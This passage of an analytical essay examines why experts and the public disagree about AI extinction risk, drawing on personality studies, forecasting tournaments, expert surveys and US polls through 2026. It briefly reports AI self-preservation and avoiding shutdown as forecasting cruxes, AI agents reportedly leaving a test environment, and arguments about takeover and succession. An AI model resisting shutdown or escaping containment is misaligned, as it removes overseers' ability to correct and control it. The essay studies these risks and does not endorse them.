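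Adjusting for AI use can hide part of anxiety's effect, just as adjusting for perceived risk can hide the effect of ideology. Anxious people may avoid chatbots and so never learn how they are useful. Adjusting for income can also hide part of the effect if anxiety affects people's careers, since people in insecure jobs have more reason to fear automation.

All the personality studies in the table measured personality and attitudes at the same time, so they can't show which came first. Traits are fairly stable, so they are more likely to influence attitudes than the reverse. But a year of reading about AI catastrophe may well lead someone to describe themselves as tense.

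A longitudinal study, which follows the same people over time, would help show how personality affects alarm about AI. Some large household surveys, such as Germany's Socio-Economic Panel, have measured the Big Five personality traits for years. If they added a question about p(doom), researchers could test whether neuroticism measured before ChatGPT appeared predicts alarm about AI now. Repeating the question every year would also show whether the same person becomes more alarmed after an anxious year, and whether alarming news about AI affects anxious people more than calm ones. The surveys would also need to record events such as job loss, which may make a person both more anxious and more hostile to AI and so could confuse the results.

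## Psychological explanations of expert disagreement since 2023

Experts disagree enormously about the dangers of AI, which suggests that temperament matters even among people who know the subject well. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists risk estimates ranging from 0% (Yann LeCun) through about 50% (Geoffrey Hinton) to almost 100% (Eliezer Yudkowsky and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy). LeCun and Hinton shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, for work on the same kind of AI, so the gap between them can't come from ignorance of how it works.

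Most people who hear such experts argue cannot check the technical claims themselves, so they have to decide whom to trust. Commentators on both sides have tried to influence that decision by offering psychological explanations for their opponents' views.

### Explanations for alarm

The economist Tyler Cowen, in *There Is No Turning Back on AI* (2023), argued that most living Americans have known only American dominance and an absence of radical technological change, which he calls living in a bubble "outside of history". People used to this bubble may imagine that stopping AI would preserve it, but he thinks it is ending anyway. He also thinks people become more pessimistic the longer they reason about the future from scratch, because it is easier to describe how AI could destroy a society than how millions of people would adapt to it.

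The blogger Scott Alexander replied that Cowen had committed the "safe uncertainty fallacy", which is to reason from "nobody can predict this" to "it will be fine". If nobody can predict what AI will do, nobody can be confident that humanity will survive it. Cowen regards extinction as one distant possibility among many, but people who are alarmed think many different paths lead to it once systems far more capable than humans pursue their own aims.

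In *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (2023), Cowen also objected that the worriers are too willing to give the state more power. Cultural theory would predict that objection from an individualist, so a critic could attribute Cowen's calm to his outlook, much as Cowen attributes other people's alarm to theirs.

Another economist, Robin Hanson, thinks people are treating AI as they have often treated outsiders. In his Quillette essay *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023), he calls this "othering", or marking out a group for suspicion or domination because it seems dangerously different. Most people now say they disapprove of othering, even towards animals, but he thinks it is becoming respectable towards AI. He attributes it partly to prejudice against machine minds and partly to a fear of change, made worse by not knowing what future AIs will be like.

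However, many people who fear an AI takeover would be just as afraid of a human dictator who could never be removed, so they may fear power rather than difference. To test this, researchers could describe a group that is quietly gaining control of a country's institutions, and tell a random half of the participants that its members are AIs and the rest that they are humans. If the AI version alarmed people much more, even when both groups had the same abilities and aims, that would be good evidence for Hanson's view.

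Hanson also has an argument that doesn't depend on anyone's psychology. A sudden takeover would require a jump in technology that was very large, improved many abilities at once, and was kept secret for a long time by a single project. He points out that each of these is rare. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum replied that the first two go together, because an AI that could improve itself would probably bring both. If each had a one-in-ten chance (an invented figure) and they were independent, the chance of all three would be 1 in 1,000. If the first always brought the second, it would be 1 in 100.

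Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, describes what people gain from warning about AI. In *The Psychology of AI Doom*, a 2024 Halloween letter in The Batch, he writes that large companies can use fear to burden their open-source competitors with regulation, and that start-ups can tell investors that a technology able to destroy the world must be worth a lot. He has also seen people make mild warnings, receive attention or praise, and become more alarmist. He thinks they then feel obliged to stay consistent with what they have already said.

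These incentives are real, but they can't explain all of the alarm. Hinton left Google in 2023 so he could speak freely about the dangers. The AI researchers whose median estimate was 5% in the 2023 survey had little to gain from anonymous answers. Ng also has interests at stake, since he invests in AI companies and strongly supports open-source AI. He accepts that motives are hard to guess and that arguments about the issues should matter most.

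*Consider chilling out in 2028* (2025), by the LessWrong writer Valentine, compares talk of AI doom to a Shepard tone, a sound that seems to rise forever but loops. Valentine suggests that some very intelligent people carry distress from infancy that they had no words for at the time, and can express it only by seeing the whole world as horrifying. In this account, they confirm one another's horror when they meet, and their talk gets more desperate because nobody comforts them.

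Valentine isn't sure this is happening, and accepts that the danger from AI is real and that the theory is hard to disprove. Valentine therefore asks readers to reconsider their focus on doom if the situation in January 2028 still feels much as it did in 2025. The first person to reply objected that most people with short timelines expected the critical period around 2032 to 2037, so an uneventful 2028 would prove little. Valentine answered that the date matters less than knowing what we should expect to see if distress is driving the alarm. One possible test is to ask people for their p(doom) before and after successful treatment for trauma. A fall would support the theory, provided that people still waiting for treatment showed no similar change.

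### Explanations for calm

The simplest explanation for some experts' calm about AI risk is wishful thinking. Someone who has children, or who has spent 20 years building AI, has strong reasons to hope that AI is safe. But hoping for something may not make people think it more likely. Zlatan Krizan and Paul Windschitl (2007) reviewed experiments on this effect and found surprisingly limited evidence for it outside simple games of chance.

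Career interest is another common explanation, since many of the people who call AI safe make their living from it. But the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all signed a 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Ng would say that such warnings help business too. If executives protect their products by playing down the danger and advertise them by stressing it, self-interest can explain anything they say about it.

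The AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit studied successionism, the less common view that the replacement of humanity by AI would be good, or at least inevitable, in *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025). He believes the view is false and dangerous, but he focuses on why it spreads rather than whether it is true.

His explanation starts with a conflict. Most people who work on making AI more capable know the basic arguments that it could be disastrous, but almost everyone wants to be the hero of their own story. It is also sad to think that AI may make human achievements obsolete, and frightening to think about extinction. Any idea that relieves these tensions has an advantage, and successionism relieves all of them. If AIs are humanity's children and worthy heirs, then the engineers building them are heroes, history is on their side and the future will be good.

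Kulveit points out that many people relieve the same tension in more ordinary ways, such as telling themselves that it is better if "the good guys" build advanced AI first. He hopes that people who know about this pressure will be more suspicious of elegant arguments that make them the hero.

AI safety researchers should be suspicious of their own belief that AI might kill everyone for the same reason, since it makes them some of the most important people in history. The conflict Kulveit describes also can't be where successionism came from, because the roboticist Hans Moravec was calling future machines our "mind children" in the 1980s, when nobody was close to building one. Kulveit could reply that he is explaining why an old idea is spreading now. Researchers could test that by checking whether, among people who build advanced AI, successionism is more common in those who think it dangerous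 than in those who think it safe.

### Trust in intelligence and trust in the world

In March 2023, while the computer scientist Scott Aaronson was working on safety at OpenAI, friends kept asking why he wasn't more frightened of AI. He explained his calm in *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, which restates the case for alarm in terms a medieval peasant could understand: an alien is about to become much smarter than us, and even if it has always been friendly, we should shackle or destroy it before it destroys us. To Aaronson this sounds like the bullies who tormented him at school for being clever. He says people now want him to play the bully, after he has spent his life opposing those who fear intelligence and has tried to befriend people smarter than he is.

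He calls this an "emotional answer" and expects that Yudkowsky could list at least 30 ways AI differs from a bullied child. The most important difference may be that a clever child is still human and cares about most of the same things other people do.

Aaronson also questions the orthogonality thesis, which says that any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. The argument for doom usually relies on this thesis. Aaronson accepts that a brilliant mind could care only about making paperclips, but thinks it would be unusual, because education has tended to improve people's goals as well as their ability to achieve them. As evidence, he says that most of the best scientists and clearest philosophers opposed the Nazis. This is weak evidence, because the regime had driven out many of those scientists for being Jewish. One of his readers also made the usual objection that an AI might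 know moral facts without acting on them.

He put the chance that AI would play a central part in human extinction at about 2%, and gave a similar or higher chance that it would play a central part in saving humanity. But these estimates don't fully explain his calm. He wrote that if the worst scenario came true, he didn't yet know whether he would side with the humans or the alien. Someone with the same estimates who was firmly on the humans' side might be much more frightened.

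In *Otherness and Control in the Age of AGI*, a 2024 series of essays, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes a more general attitude behind such differences. He calls it "deep atheism", a basic distrust of both nature and intelligence. An ordinary atheist may still feel that the world is somehow on our side, or that very intelligent beings tend to become good, but a deep atheist expects neither. Deep atheists see that children die of disease and that a brilliant mind can want something terrible, and conclude that the future will go well only if someone with good values steers it. Carlsmith finds this attitude in Yudkowsky's writing. Aaronson, who trusts intelligence, is much further from it.

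Carlsmith doesn't use this analysis to dismiss the danger, whose probability he has put above 10%. He is more concerned that someone who trusts only their own values may end up wanting to control other people as well as AI, because other people's values also differ from theirs. For this reason he takes Hanson's criticism seriously.

A deep atheist could answer that distrust of nature is a reasonable response to smallpox and earthquakes. Someone more trusting could point out that life has become much longer and safer as people have learned more. Psychologists can measure something close to this attitude with a questionnaire by Jeremy Clifton and colleagues (2019), which covers people's most basic beliefs about the world, including whether it is safe or dangerous. If AI researchers answered it and also gave their p(doom), we would learn whether experts with more basic trust are calmer about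 AI.

### Eight weeks of argument

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes an attempt to find out what the two sides really disagree about. In April and May 2023, the institute brought together 11 people who were sceptical of AI risk and 11 who were concerned about it. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of short-term forecasting. The concerned participants were specialists recommended by members of the effective altruism movement and by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project. For eight weeks the participants read, made forecasts and debated online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

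These were the median forecasts:

| Question | Sceptical group | Concerned group |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same question, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI that outperforms humans at over 95% of economically relevant work by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Extinction or other very severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year in which AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

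The gap on existential catastrophe narrowed from about 25 percentage points to 20, almost entirely because the concerned group became less worried. Many participants attributed changes in their forecasts to something other than the project's arguments. The results also count somewhat against Cowen's idea that people argue themselves into pessimism, because dozens of hours of argument made neither group much more pessimistic. But the participants were arguing with opponents, and Cowen may have meant people who reason alone or with friends.

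Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain much of the gap. The institute found that each group could summarise the other's arguments well. However, one reader noticed that the sceptics had left out the first point in the concerned group's own summary, that survival requires many things to go right.

The participants also looked for cruxes, which are questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their minds about 2100. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find that AI had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The participants expected the answer to close only about 1.2 points of a 22.7-point gap. Another useful question was whether their own peers would change their minds, which suggests that both groups expected to be influenced by people they already trusted.

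The institute concluded that much of the disagreement came from worldview, in a broader sense than political left and right. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from the fact that more intelligent species have often wiped out less intelligent ones, as humans did with many large mammals. They also gave more weight to multi-step theoretical arguments, which the sceptics thought were a poor guide to the future.

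The difference over theoretical arguments may come more from the subject than from the people. Nothing like advanced AI has existed before, so anyone who thinks it will be catastrophic has to explain, in several steps, why the future will differ from the past, while a sceptic can point to the past. Researchers could check this by having the same people debate a topic on which the superforecasters are the ones predicting something unprecedented.

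The institute also saw hints of a personality difference. The sceptics were more likely to meet deadlines and communicated faster by email, which might mean they were more conscientious. Early readers of the report suggested that the concerned group might be higher in openness. But nobody gave the participants a personality test, and superforecasters are used to working through long lists of questions.

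### Does such stubborn disagreement need a psychological explanation?

The small shift in the AI project is not very unusual. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars who had worked with their opponents on other topics whether anyone's beliefs had changed. About 34% said yes, 24% said no and 41% said it was complicated.

Perfectly rational people can also disagree. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* explains the mathematician Robert Aumann's theorem that ideally rational people must agree if they start with the same assumptions and know one another's final estimates. Real people start with different assumptions. Someone who starts by treating AI as another new technology and someone who starts by treating it as a new species can both reason well and still end up far apart.

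Some of the spread in experts' p(doom) estimates may come from how they interpret the question. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from Georgetown University's CSET, illustrates this with a die. Suppose one side has a star, two are blank and nobody can see the other three. Someone who counts only the known star will put the chance of rolling a star at one in six, while someone who also counts the three hidden sides, because they could all be stars, will say four in six. They have the same information and temperament, but one number is four times the other. Asking experts for a lowest and a highest reasonable p(doom) would show how much of their disagreement comes from this.

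Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, think psychology plays a part in expert disagreement. In 2022 they ran a tournament in which 169 specialists and superforecasters debated threats to humanity for four months. Neither side changed the other's views much, despite incentives to share their best arguments. The researchers suggest that people looked for evidence that confirmed their existing beliefs, especially about the distant future, where nobody would soon prove them wrong.

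The researchers support this with two findings about the strongest believers in AI risk. These people made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was about the distant future. The first finding is weak evidence of bias, because anyone who thinks AI will become dangerous only when it is far more capable should make such forecasts. The second is stronger evidence, because the researchers could check the estimates and found them wrong.

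### What later forecasts add

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025) checks the tournament's forecasts on short-term questions that have since been resolved. Both the superforecasters and the specialists underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The superforecasters had given this outcome a 2.3% chance and the specialists 8.6%. Across this outcome and the results on three AI benchmarks, the superforecasters' average probability was 9.7% and the specialists' was 24.6%.

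These results make Valentine's comparison with a looping sound less convincing, because AI was improving faster than people had expected. But they don't show that the specialists are right about extinction. Across all 38 questions with known answers, the two groups were about equally accurate, partly because the specialists had been more overoptimistic about some green technologies. Accuracy on short-term questions also had almost no correlation with people's forecasts of existential risk, so the groups' records don't yet show which one to trust.

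A survey from May and June 2026 suggests that the groups disagree less about smaller disasters. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. The median superforecaster said 70% and the general public 35%. Superforecasters therefore take some dangers from AI seriously and are not simply calm by temperament.

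In the same survey, the median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe that killed over 10% of humanity by 2100 at 2% if AI progressed slowly up to 2030, and at 10% if it progressed rapidly. If two people accepted both figures, but one was 90% sure of rapid progress and the other was 90% sure of slow progress, their overall estimates would be 9.2% and 2.8%, a ratio of about three. At the end of the eight-week project, the concerned group's estimate was still more than 160 times the sceptics'. The two studies asked about different outcomes, but beliefs about the speed of progress can't account for a gap that large.

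### Tools, agents and unfamiliar concepts

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed a wider range of experts. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 took part. They rated how familiar they were with several technical concepts and how much they agreed with nine statements about AI.

The experts' answers formed two clusters. Those who saw AI as a "controllable tool" tended to think that future systems would have no goals of their own, that people could always turn them off and that others exaggerated the catastrophic risks. Those who saw it as an "uncontrollable agent" expected advanced AI to try to preserve itself and thought researchers should worry about catastrophe. When asked for the biggest misconception about AI risk, one expert named the belief that people can turn off AIs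 that misbehave, and another named the belief that AI will eventually destroy humans.

Many of the experts knew little about the ideas behind the alarm over AI. For example, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name, and only 21% knew it at least fairly well. Instrumental convergence is the idea that almost any goal gives a system reason to gain resources and stay switched on. Among those who knew "scalable oversight", the study of how people could supervise AI more capable than themselves, 15% thought we could always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest.

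Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research. That is plausible, but people who are already worried also have more reason to read about AI safety. The link is also modest, since familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with the view that people overstate catastrophic risks, which explains about 5% of the variance. Sceptics could also argue that alarm comes from ignorance, because the most concerned experts knew slightly less about machine learning itself.

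Field tried to change participants' minds by giving each one of four short texts. Three were warnings about advanced technology, and the fourth was a news article that didn't mention extinction. None clearly changed anyone's views. Only 87 people got past this stage, or about 22 per text, so the study could have detected only large effects.

The evidence that career interest explains the disagreement is mixed. People in industry were the most likely to say that others overstate the catastrophic risks (an average of 3.57 on a five-point scale, against 3.27 for academics and 1.57 for safety researchers), but they were the least likely to say that safety work wastes time. The published percentages and averages imply that these comparisons involve only about 14 people from industry and seven or eight safety researchers, so they are weak evidence about either group.

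### How people sort themselves into camps

Most of the safety researchers in Field's study came from the Cambridge fellowship on AI risk where he conducted it. People who apply for such a fellowship usually already think the risk is serious, and many learn its vocabulary there, so it is unsurprising that these researchers were both worried and familiar with instrumental convergence.

The same sorting happens throughout the field. Suppose 10,000 students hear the argument for AI risk and 500 find it convincing. If 20% of those 500 go into AI safety and 0.2% of the others do, the field gains 100 people who accept the argument and 19 who doubt it. About 84% of its new members accept an argument that convinced 5% of the students who heard it, even though nobody has learned anything new.

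AI companies attract people in a similar way. An engineer who thinks advanced AI will probably kill everyone is less likely to take a job building it, and more likely to resign, so those who remain are less worried than those who left. Superforecasters qualify by doing well on short-term questions, where expecting little change is often right. In the 2022 tournament, a simple rule that predicted no change did better than the typical individual forecaster. The habit of expecting little change could make superforecasters too slow to expect something unprecedented.

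Once people have joined a camp, they also influence one another, which can make their errors correlate. If the errors of 100 experts correlated at 0.2 (an invented figure), their average would be about as reliable as that of five experts with independent errors, because 100 / (1 + 99 × 0.2) ≈ 4.8. A letter with 100 signatures from one camp may therefore be much weaker evidence than it looks.

Specialists' views still deserve weight because specialists usually know their subject best. Heart surgeons also chose their profession, and people rightly trust them about heart surgery. But people can check surgeons' judgment against patient outcomes, while nobody has comparable results for extinction by AI. Without such results, experts who belong to neither camp are especially informative. Most of Field's respondents were academics outside AI safety, and they agreed on average that technical researchers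 should be concerned about catastrophic risks. However, only about one in ten of the people he contacted replied, and those interested in the subject were probably more likely to reply.

Researchers could measure the sorting directly by asking students for their p(doom) when they begin a degree in machine learning and again five years later. If those who go into AI safety were already much more worried at the start, selection explains much of the difference between the camps. If they began with the same views as the other students, they must have changed their minds later, because of either what they learned or the people around them.

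## How public feeling about AI changed between 2022 and late 2026

Experts were arguing about the dangers of AI long before most people had used it. In November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that anyone could try for free, and the argument soon reached the public. Polls in the United States show one sharp rise in concern, in 2023. Later changes have mostly been slower, and in a few cases concern fell, despite a run of alarming news in September 2026.

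### The jump in 2023

To find out whether opinion has changed, pollsters have to repeat a question word for word. The Pew Research Center has asked Americans since 2021 how the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel. Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026) gives these results:

| | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
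| More concerned than excited | 37% | 38% | 52% | 51% | 50% | 52% |
| Equally concerned and excited | 45% | 46% | 36% | 38% | 38% | 37% |
| More excited than concerned | 18% | 15% | 10% | 11% | 10% | 9% |

The latest figures come from a Pew Research Center (2026) survey of 3,488 adults in late June. Concern rose by 14 points between the 2022 and 2023 surveys and has hardly changed since.

Pew ran its 2022 survey in mid-December, about two weeks after ChatGPT came out, and concern was only one point higher than the year before. So the release itself didn't alarm people, at least not immediately. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, published an open letter asking AI companies to pause work on their most powerful systems for six months. In May hundreds of researchers and executives signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a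 global priority. When YouGov put the same statement to 1,001 voters in July, 70% agreed, Kestin and Soares report. The letter and the statement may each have caused some of the rise in concern that Pew found in its next survey, in August 2023, but so may eight months of using chatbots and reading about them.

Americans' concern about extinction, by contrast, fell and then returned to about its 2023 level by 2026. In April 2023, after the first letter but before the second, YouGov asked 20,810 American adults about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race", and 46% were very or somewhat concerned. According to YouGov (2025), the share was 37% in March 2025 and 43% in June. It was 45% in YouGov's 2026 poll.

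### Gradual changes in 2024 and 2025

People's expectations of AI's effects got worse even while some of Pew's figures did not change. The share of Americans who told YouGov that AI would affect society negatively rose from 34% in December 2024 to 40% in March 2025 and 47% in June. Pew Research Center (2026) found that 71% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in the country over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. According to Gallup (2026), the share who trusted businesses at least somewhat to use AI responsibly fell from 31% to 27% in a year, and from 30% to 20% among adults under 30.

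Some measures improved. The share of workers who told YouGov that AI would cut jobs in their own industry fell from 48% in August 2024 to 31% in June 2025. Even after its fall, Gallup's figure for trust in businesses was somewhat higher than in 2023 and 2024.

In October 2025, Yahoo/YouGov (2025) asked 1,770 adults how likely several predictions were to come true "at some point in the future". 53% thought it very or somewhat likely that "AI will destroy humanity", but the question had no time limit and people could not answer "not sure". They also tended to call every prediction on the list likely. 61% thought AI would probably never surpass human intelligence, and 63% thought it would probably become so intellectually advanced that humans could no longer control it. Those shares add up to 124%, so at least about a quarter of the sample must have given both answers. Some may have meant only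 that either could happen. Others may have ticked "somewhat likely" for anything that sounded plausible.

### September 2026

In the second week of September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and accused it of "gambling with our lives". *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) also quotes his claim that the people building the technology "earnestly believe that it could kill us all". Evan Hubinger, a scientist at Anthropic, had publicly put the chance of an existential catastrophe within a decade at more than 10%. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, published a long essay asking the leading American AI companies to cooperate on slowing down, and Elon Musk and Sam Altman endorsed it. OpenAI had reported that some of its AI agents had left a test environment over the summer.

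In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September, 69% had followed reports of AI companies calling for slower development and more oversight. Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026) reports that 39% thought AI was having a negative impact on society, up from 36% in August and the highest share since Reuters/Ipsos began asking the question in March. Only 11% thought the impact was positive.

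A rise of three points could easily be due to chance. The September poll had a margin of error of three points, and if the August poll had the same margin, the margin for the difference is about 3 × √2, or 4.2 points. A real rise of three points in a month would be fast, but two polls can't show whether it will continue.

In a Quinnipiac University poll released on 30 September, 53% of respondents expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, and 34% expected more good than harm. These figures had changed little since March. In the same poll, 73% were either very concerned (38%) or somewhat concerned (35%) that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival".

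Anyone who set Quinnipiac's 73% beside YouGov's 46% from 2023 would see an enormous rise in fear. Most of the difference probably comes from the words "could potentially". In August 2023 another YouGov poll asked voters whether AI could someday threaten the existence of the human race, and about three quarters of both parties said yes, as WIOD's *Poll* (2023) reports. The table shows how much the answers vary with the wording:

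| What people answered | Date | Source | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether AI could someday threaten humanity's existence | August 2023 | WIOD | 75% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans said yes |
| How concerned they were that AI will end the human race | April 2023 | YouGov | 46% very or somewhat concerned |
| How likely it is that AI will destroy humanity | October 2025 | Yahoo/YouGov | 53% very or somewhat likely |
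| How great the chance is that advanced AI could destroy humanity | September 2026 | Landymore, on a Politico poll | About two thirds said at least "moderate" |
| How concerned they were that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | September 2026 | Quinnipiac University Poll | 73% very or somewhat concerned |

In 2025 Gallup asked people to choose whether AI is "just the latest in a long line of technological advancements" or something very different that threatens humans and society. BetaNews' *Half of Americans think AI is a threat, the other half don't* (2025) reports that 49% chose each answer.

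### The Chapman fear survey

Chapman University in California asks Americans every year how afraid they are of a long list of things. The 2026 results, published on 20 October, put AI in the top ten for the first time. AI "harming the political process" came third, and AI "hurting the economy" came seventh, according to Marketplace's *Americans increasingly fear AI, new survey finds* (2026). Fear of corrupt government officials came first, as usual. Tangermann (2026), in *Americans Are Officially More Scared of AI*, notes that both AI items ranked above the fear of a loved one becoming seriously ill.

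These results can't be a reaction to the events of September, because Chapman collected its data in the spring. The new ranking may not reflect a rise in fear either. Chapman University's *The Chapman Survey of American Fears, Wave 11* (2025) listed only one fear about AI, that it would replace people at work, and 49.2% of respondents were afraid or very afraid of it. The two items that reached the top ten seem to be new. Madata.GR's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη στους δέκα μεγαλύτερους φόβους των Αμερικανών για πρώτη φορά* (2026), a Greek news report, puts the share worried about AI's impact in 2026 at 51.9%, which is close to the 2025 figure, though the questions differ.

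### Mood, news or evidence?

People might have become more concerned about AI because they felt gloomier in general, because AI was constantly in the news, or because they learned something that made the danger seem more likely.

A gloomier mood is a poor explanation for the 2023 jump in concern about AI. Americans were becoming more cheerful about the economy at the time, with the University of Michigan's index of consumer sentiment rising from about 60 in December 2022 to about 69 in August 2023. If mood had been the main influence, concern should have fallen.

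Mood doesn't explain the later changes well either, since it should push unrelated fears in the same direction. In the *Chapman Survey of American Fears* (2025), fear of unemployment rose by 14.5 points between 2024 and 2025, but fear of serious illness and of biological warfare fell slightly. In 2026 some fears rose again while others, such as fear of air pollution and of terrorist attacks, declined. Workers in YouGov's polls became less worried about their own industry while people became more pessimistic about AI and society. Worry about money could still play a part. In the Yahoo/YouGov poll, 60% felt more anxious about their finances than a year before, and someone who fears for their job for other reasons may well start to fear AI too.

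News and evidence are harder to separate, because most people get their evidence about AI from the news. But stories with the same amount of coverage can differ in how much they reveal. Coxon's resignation and Hubinger's estimate showed that some well-informed people were alarmed, which anyone who had followed the subject already knew. OpenAI's report described something AI systems had done. If people respond to evidence, a report like that should make them more worried about losing control of AI, but not much more worried about deepfakes or jobs. If they respond mainly to the amount of coverage, any big AI story should raise most of these worries together, and the worries should subside when the coverage does.

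The rise in 2023 has lasted three years, so it was more than a brief scare. But AI has also stayed in the news, so either explanation could account for how long the rise has lasted. The fall in concern about extinction between 2023 and early 2025 looks more like fading attention, because AI became far more capable over those two years. But some people may have been reassured that nothing terrible had happened.

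The most plausible explanation for the change in public feeling in 2023 is that heavy news coverage drew people's attention to a real change in the technology. Public feeling hardly changed in September 2026, and the resignation, the essay and the polls came so close together that no poll could isolate the effect of any one event.

Better data could settle more of this. Pew draws its samples from a standing panel, so it may have questioned some of the same people in 2022 and 2023. If so, it could check whether those who followed AI news changed their minds most. A pollster who was already running a survey when a major story broke could compare answers from just before and just after. If the survey also covered general mood and several unrelated dangers, the comparison would show whether people had become more worried about AI in particular or about everything.

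### Do extinction stories crowd out other concerns?

Some critics say that talk about AI causing extinction distracts people from the harm AI is already doing. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

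Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned people to four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short introductions. One group's headlines were about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, another's were about present harms such as bias and misinformation, and the third's were about AI's benefits. The fourth group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups' texts would differ only in content.

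The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. If these headlines were a distraction, they should also have lowered ratings of present harms. These were the effects:

| Rating of present harms | Experiment | Scale | Effect of extinction headlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | First | 1 to 5 | +0.18 |
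| AI's capability to cause them | Third | 1 to 5 | +0.12* |
| How likely they are | Second | 1 to 10 | +0.36* |
| How likely they are | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.07* |
| How great their impact would be | Second | 1 to 10 | −0.42* |
| How great their impact would be | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.11* |

\* Could be chance, after correction for the number of tests.

The only sign of distraction is the 0.42-point fall in the second experiment. It narrowly missed statistical significance and did not recur in the larger third experiment. In every group in that experiment, people thought present harms were more likely than existential ones but expected both to have about the same impact if they happened.

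Reading a few headlines about extinction doesn't seem to make people care less about bias or misinformation. But a reader can rate two dangers highly at once, while newspapers have limited front-page space and parliaments have limited time, so extinction could still crowd out other subjects in both.

### Fear, hope and concrete harms

Another experiment compared frightening and hopeful messages. Three quarters of the 1,200 American participants, chosen at random, read one of three articles about catastrophic AI risk, and the rest read none. The first article described only the dangers, the second stressed promising efforts to reduce them, and the third moved from fear to hope.

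The frightening article caused the largest increases in perceived risk and in support for a six-month pause in AI development. Among its readers, 9% rated the existential risk from AI seven, the highest score, compared with 2% of those who read nothing. All three articles increased support for a federal regulator. The hopeful one increased it slightly more than the others, perhaps because its readers were more confident that regulation would work, but the differences could be due to chance. Readers found the frightening article less credible. Since there was only one article of each kind, something other than emotional tone may explain some of these results.

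*From Catastrophic to Concrete*, published in November 2025, asked which messages would make people most likely to act, such as by signing a petition or contacting a representative. Each of the 1,063 American respondents answered 15 questions. For each question, they saw four messages drawn at random from a set of 18 and picked the most and the least compelling. The set included three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk.

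Existential risk scored lowest of the six themes overall. It ranked last or second to last in most demographic groups, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24, so the claim in the paper's abstract that it scored lowest in all groups is slightly too strong.

This result is compatible with the success of the frightening article. That experiment compared a message about catastrophe with no message, whereas here people had to choose between messages. A message that ranks last might still persuade many people who hear it alone. The respondents also only said what would move them, and nobody checked whether they signed anything or contacted anyone.

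The Harvard event gave people an hour of argument instead of a short text. Their average estimate of the risk rose from 50.5% before the talk to 56.9% afterwards. The median answer moved from the 40–60% bracket to the 60–80% bracket, which makes the change look larger because the brackets were wide. Listeners, especially newcomers, also became a little more confident in their estimates.

About 180 people chose to attend, and 89 of them answered both times. Almost all of those 89 already agreed that reducing the risk should be a global priority, compared with about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. The talk might have affected a less interested audience more, because they would have had more to learn, or less, because they might not have listened. Kestin and Soares asked their questions straight after the event, so they couldn't measure whether the change lasted.

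### Why so few people act on their concern

Most Americans tell pollsters they are concerned about extinction by AI, but few treat it as a pressing political issue. Only 6% of voters named AI among their top two issues in the poll Jain reported. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* describes a similar pattern in a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries, where AI ranked below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. Most people who worry about climate change never join a protest either, so the gap between concern and action isn't peculiar to AI.

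The wording of polls explains part of the gap. Nearly half of the 73% in Quinnipiac's poll were only "somewhat" concerned, and the question was about what AI could potentially do, so their answers don't mean they think extinction is likely. The evidence that wording matters comes from comparing separate polls. A pollster could test this properly by giving random halves of one sample the "could" and "will" versions, then asking both groups what they had done about AI.

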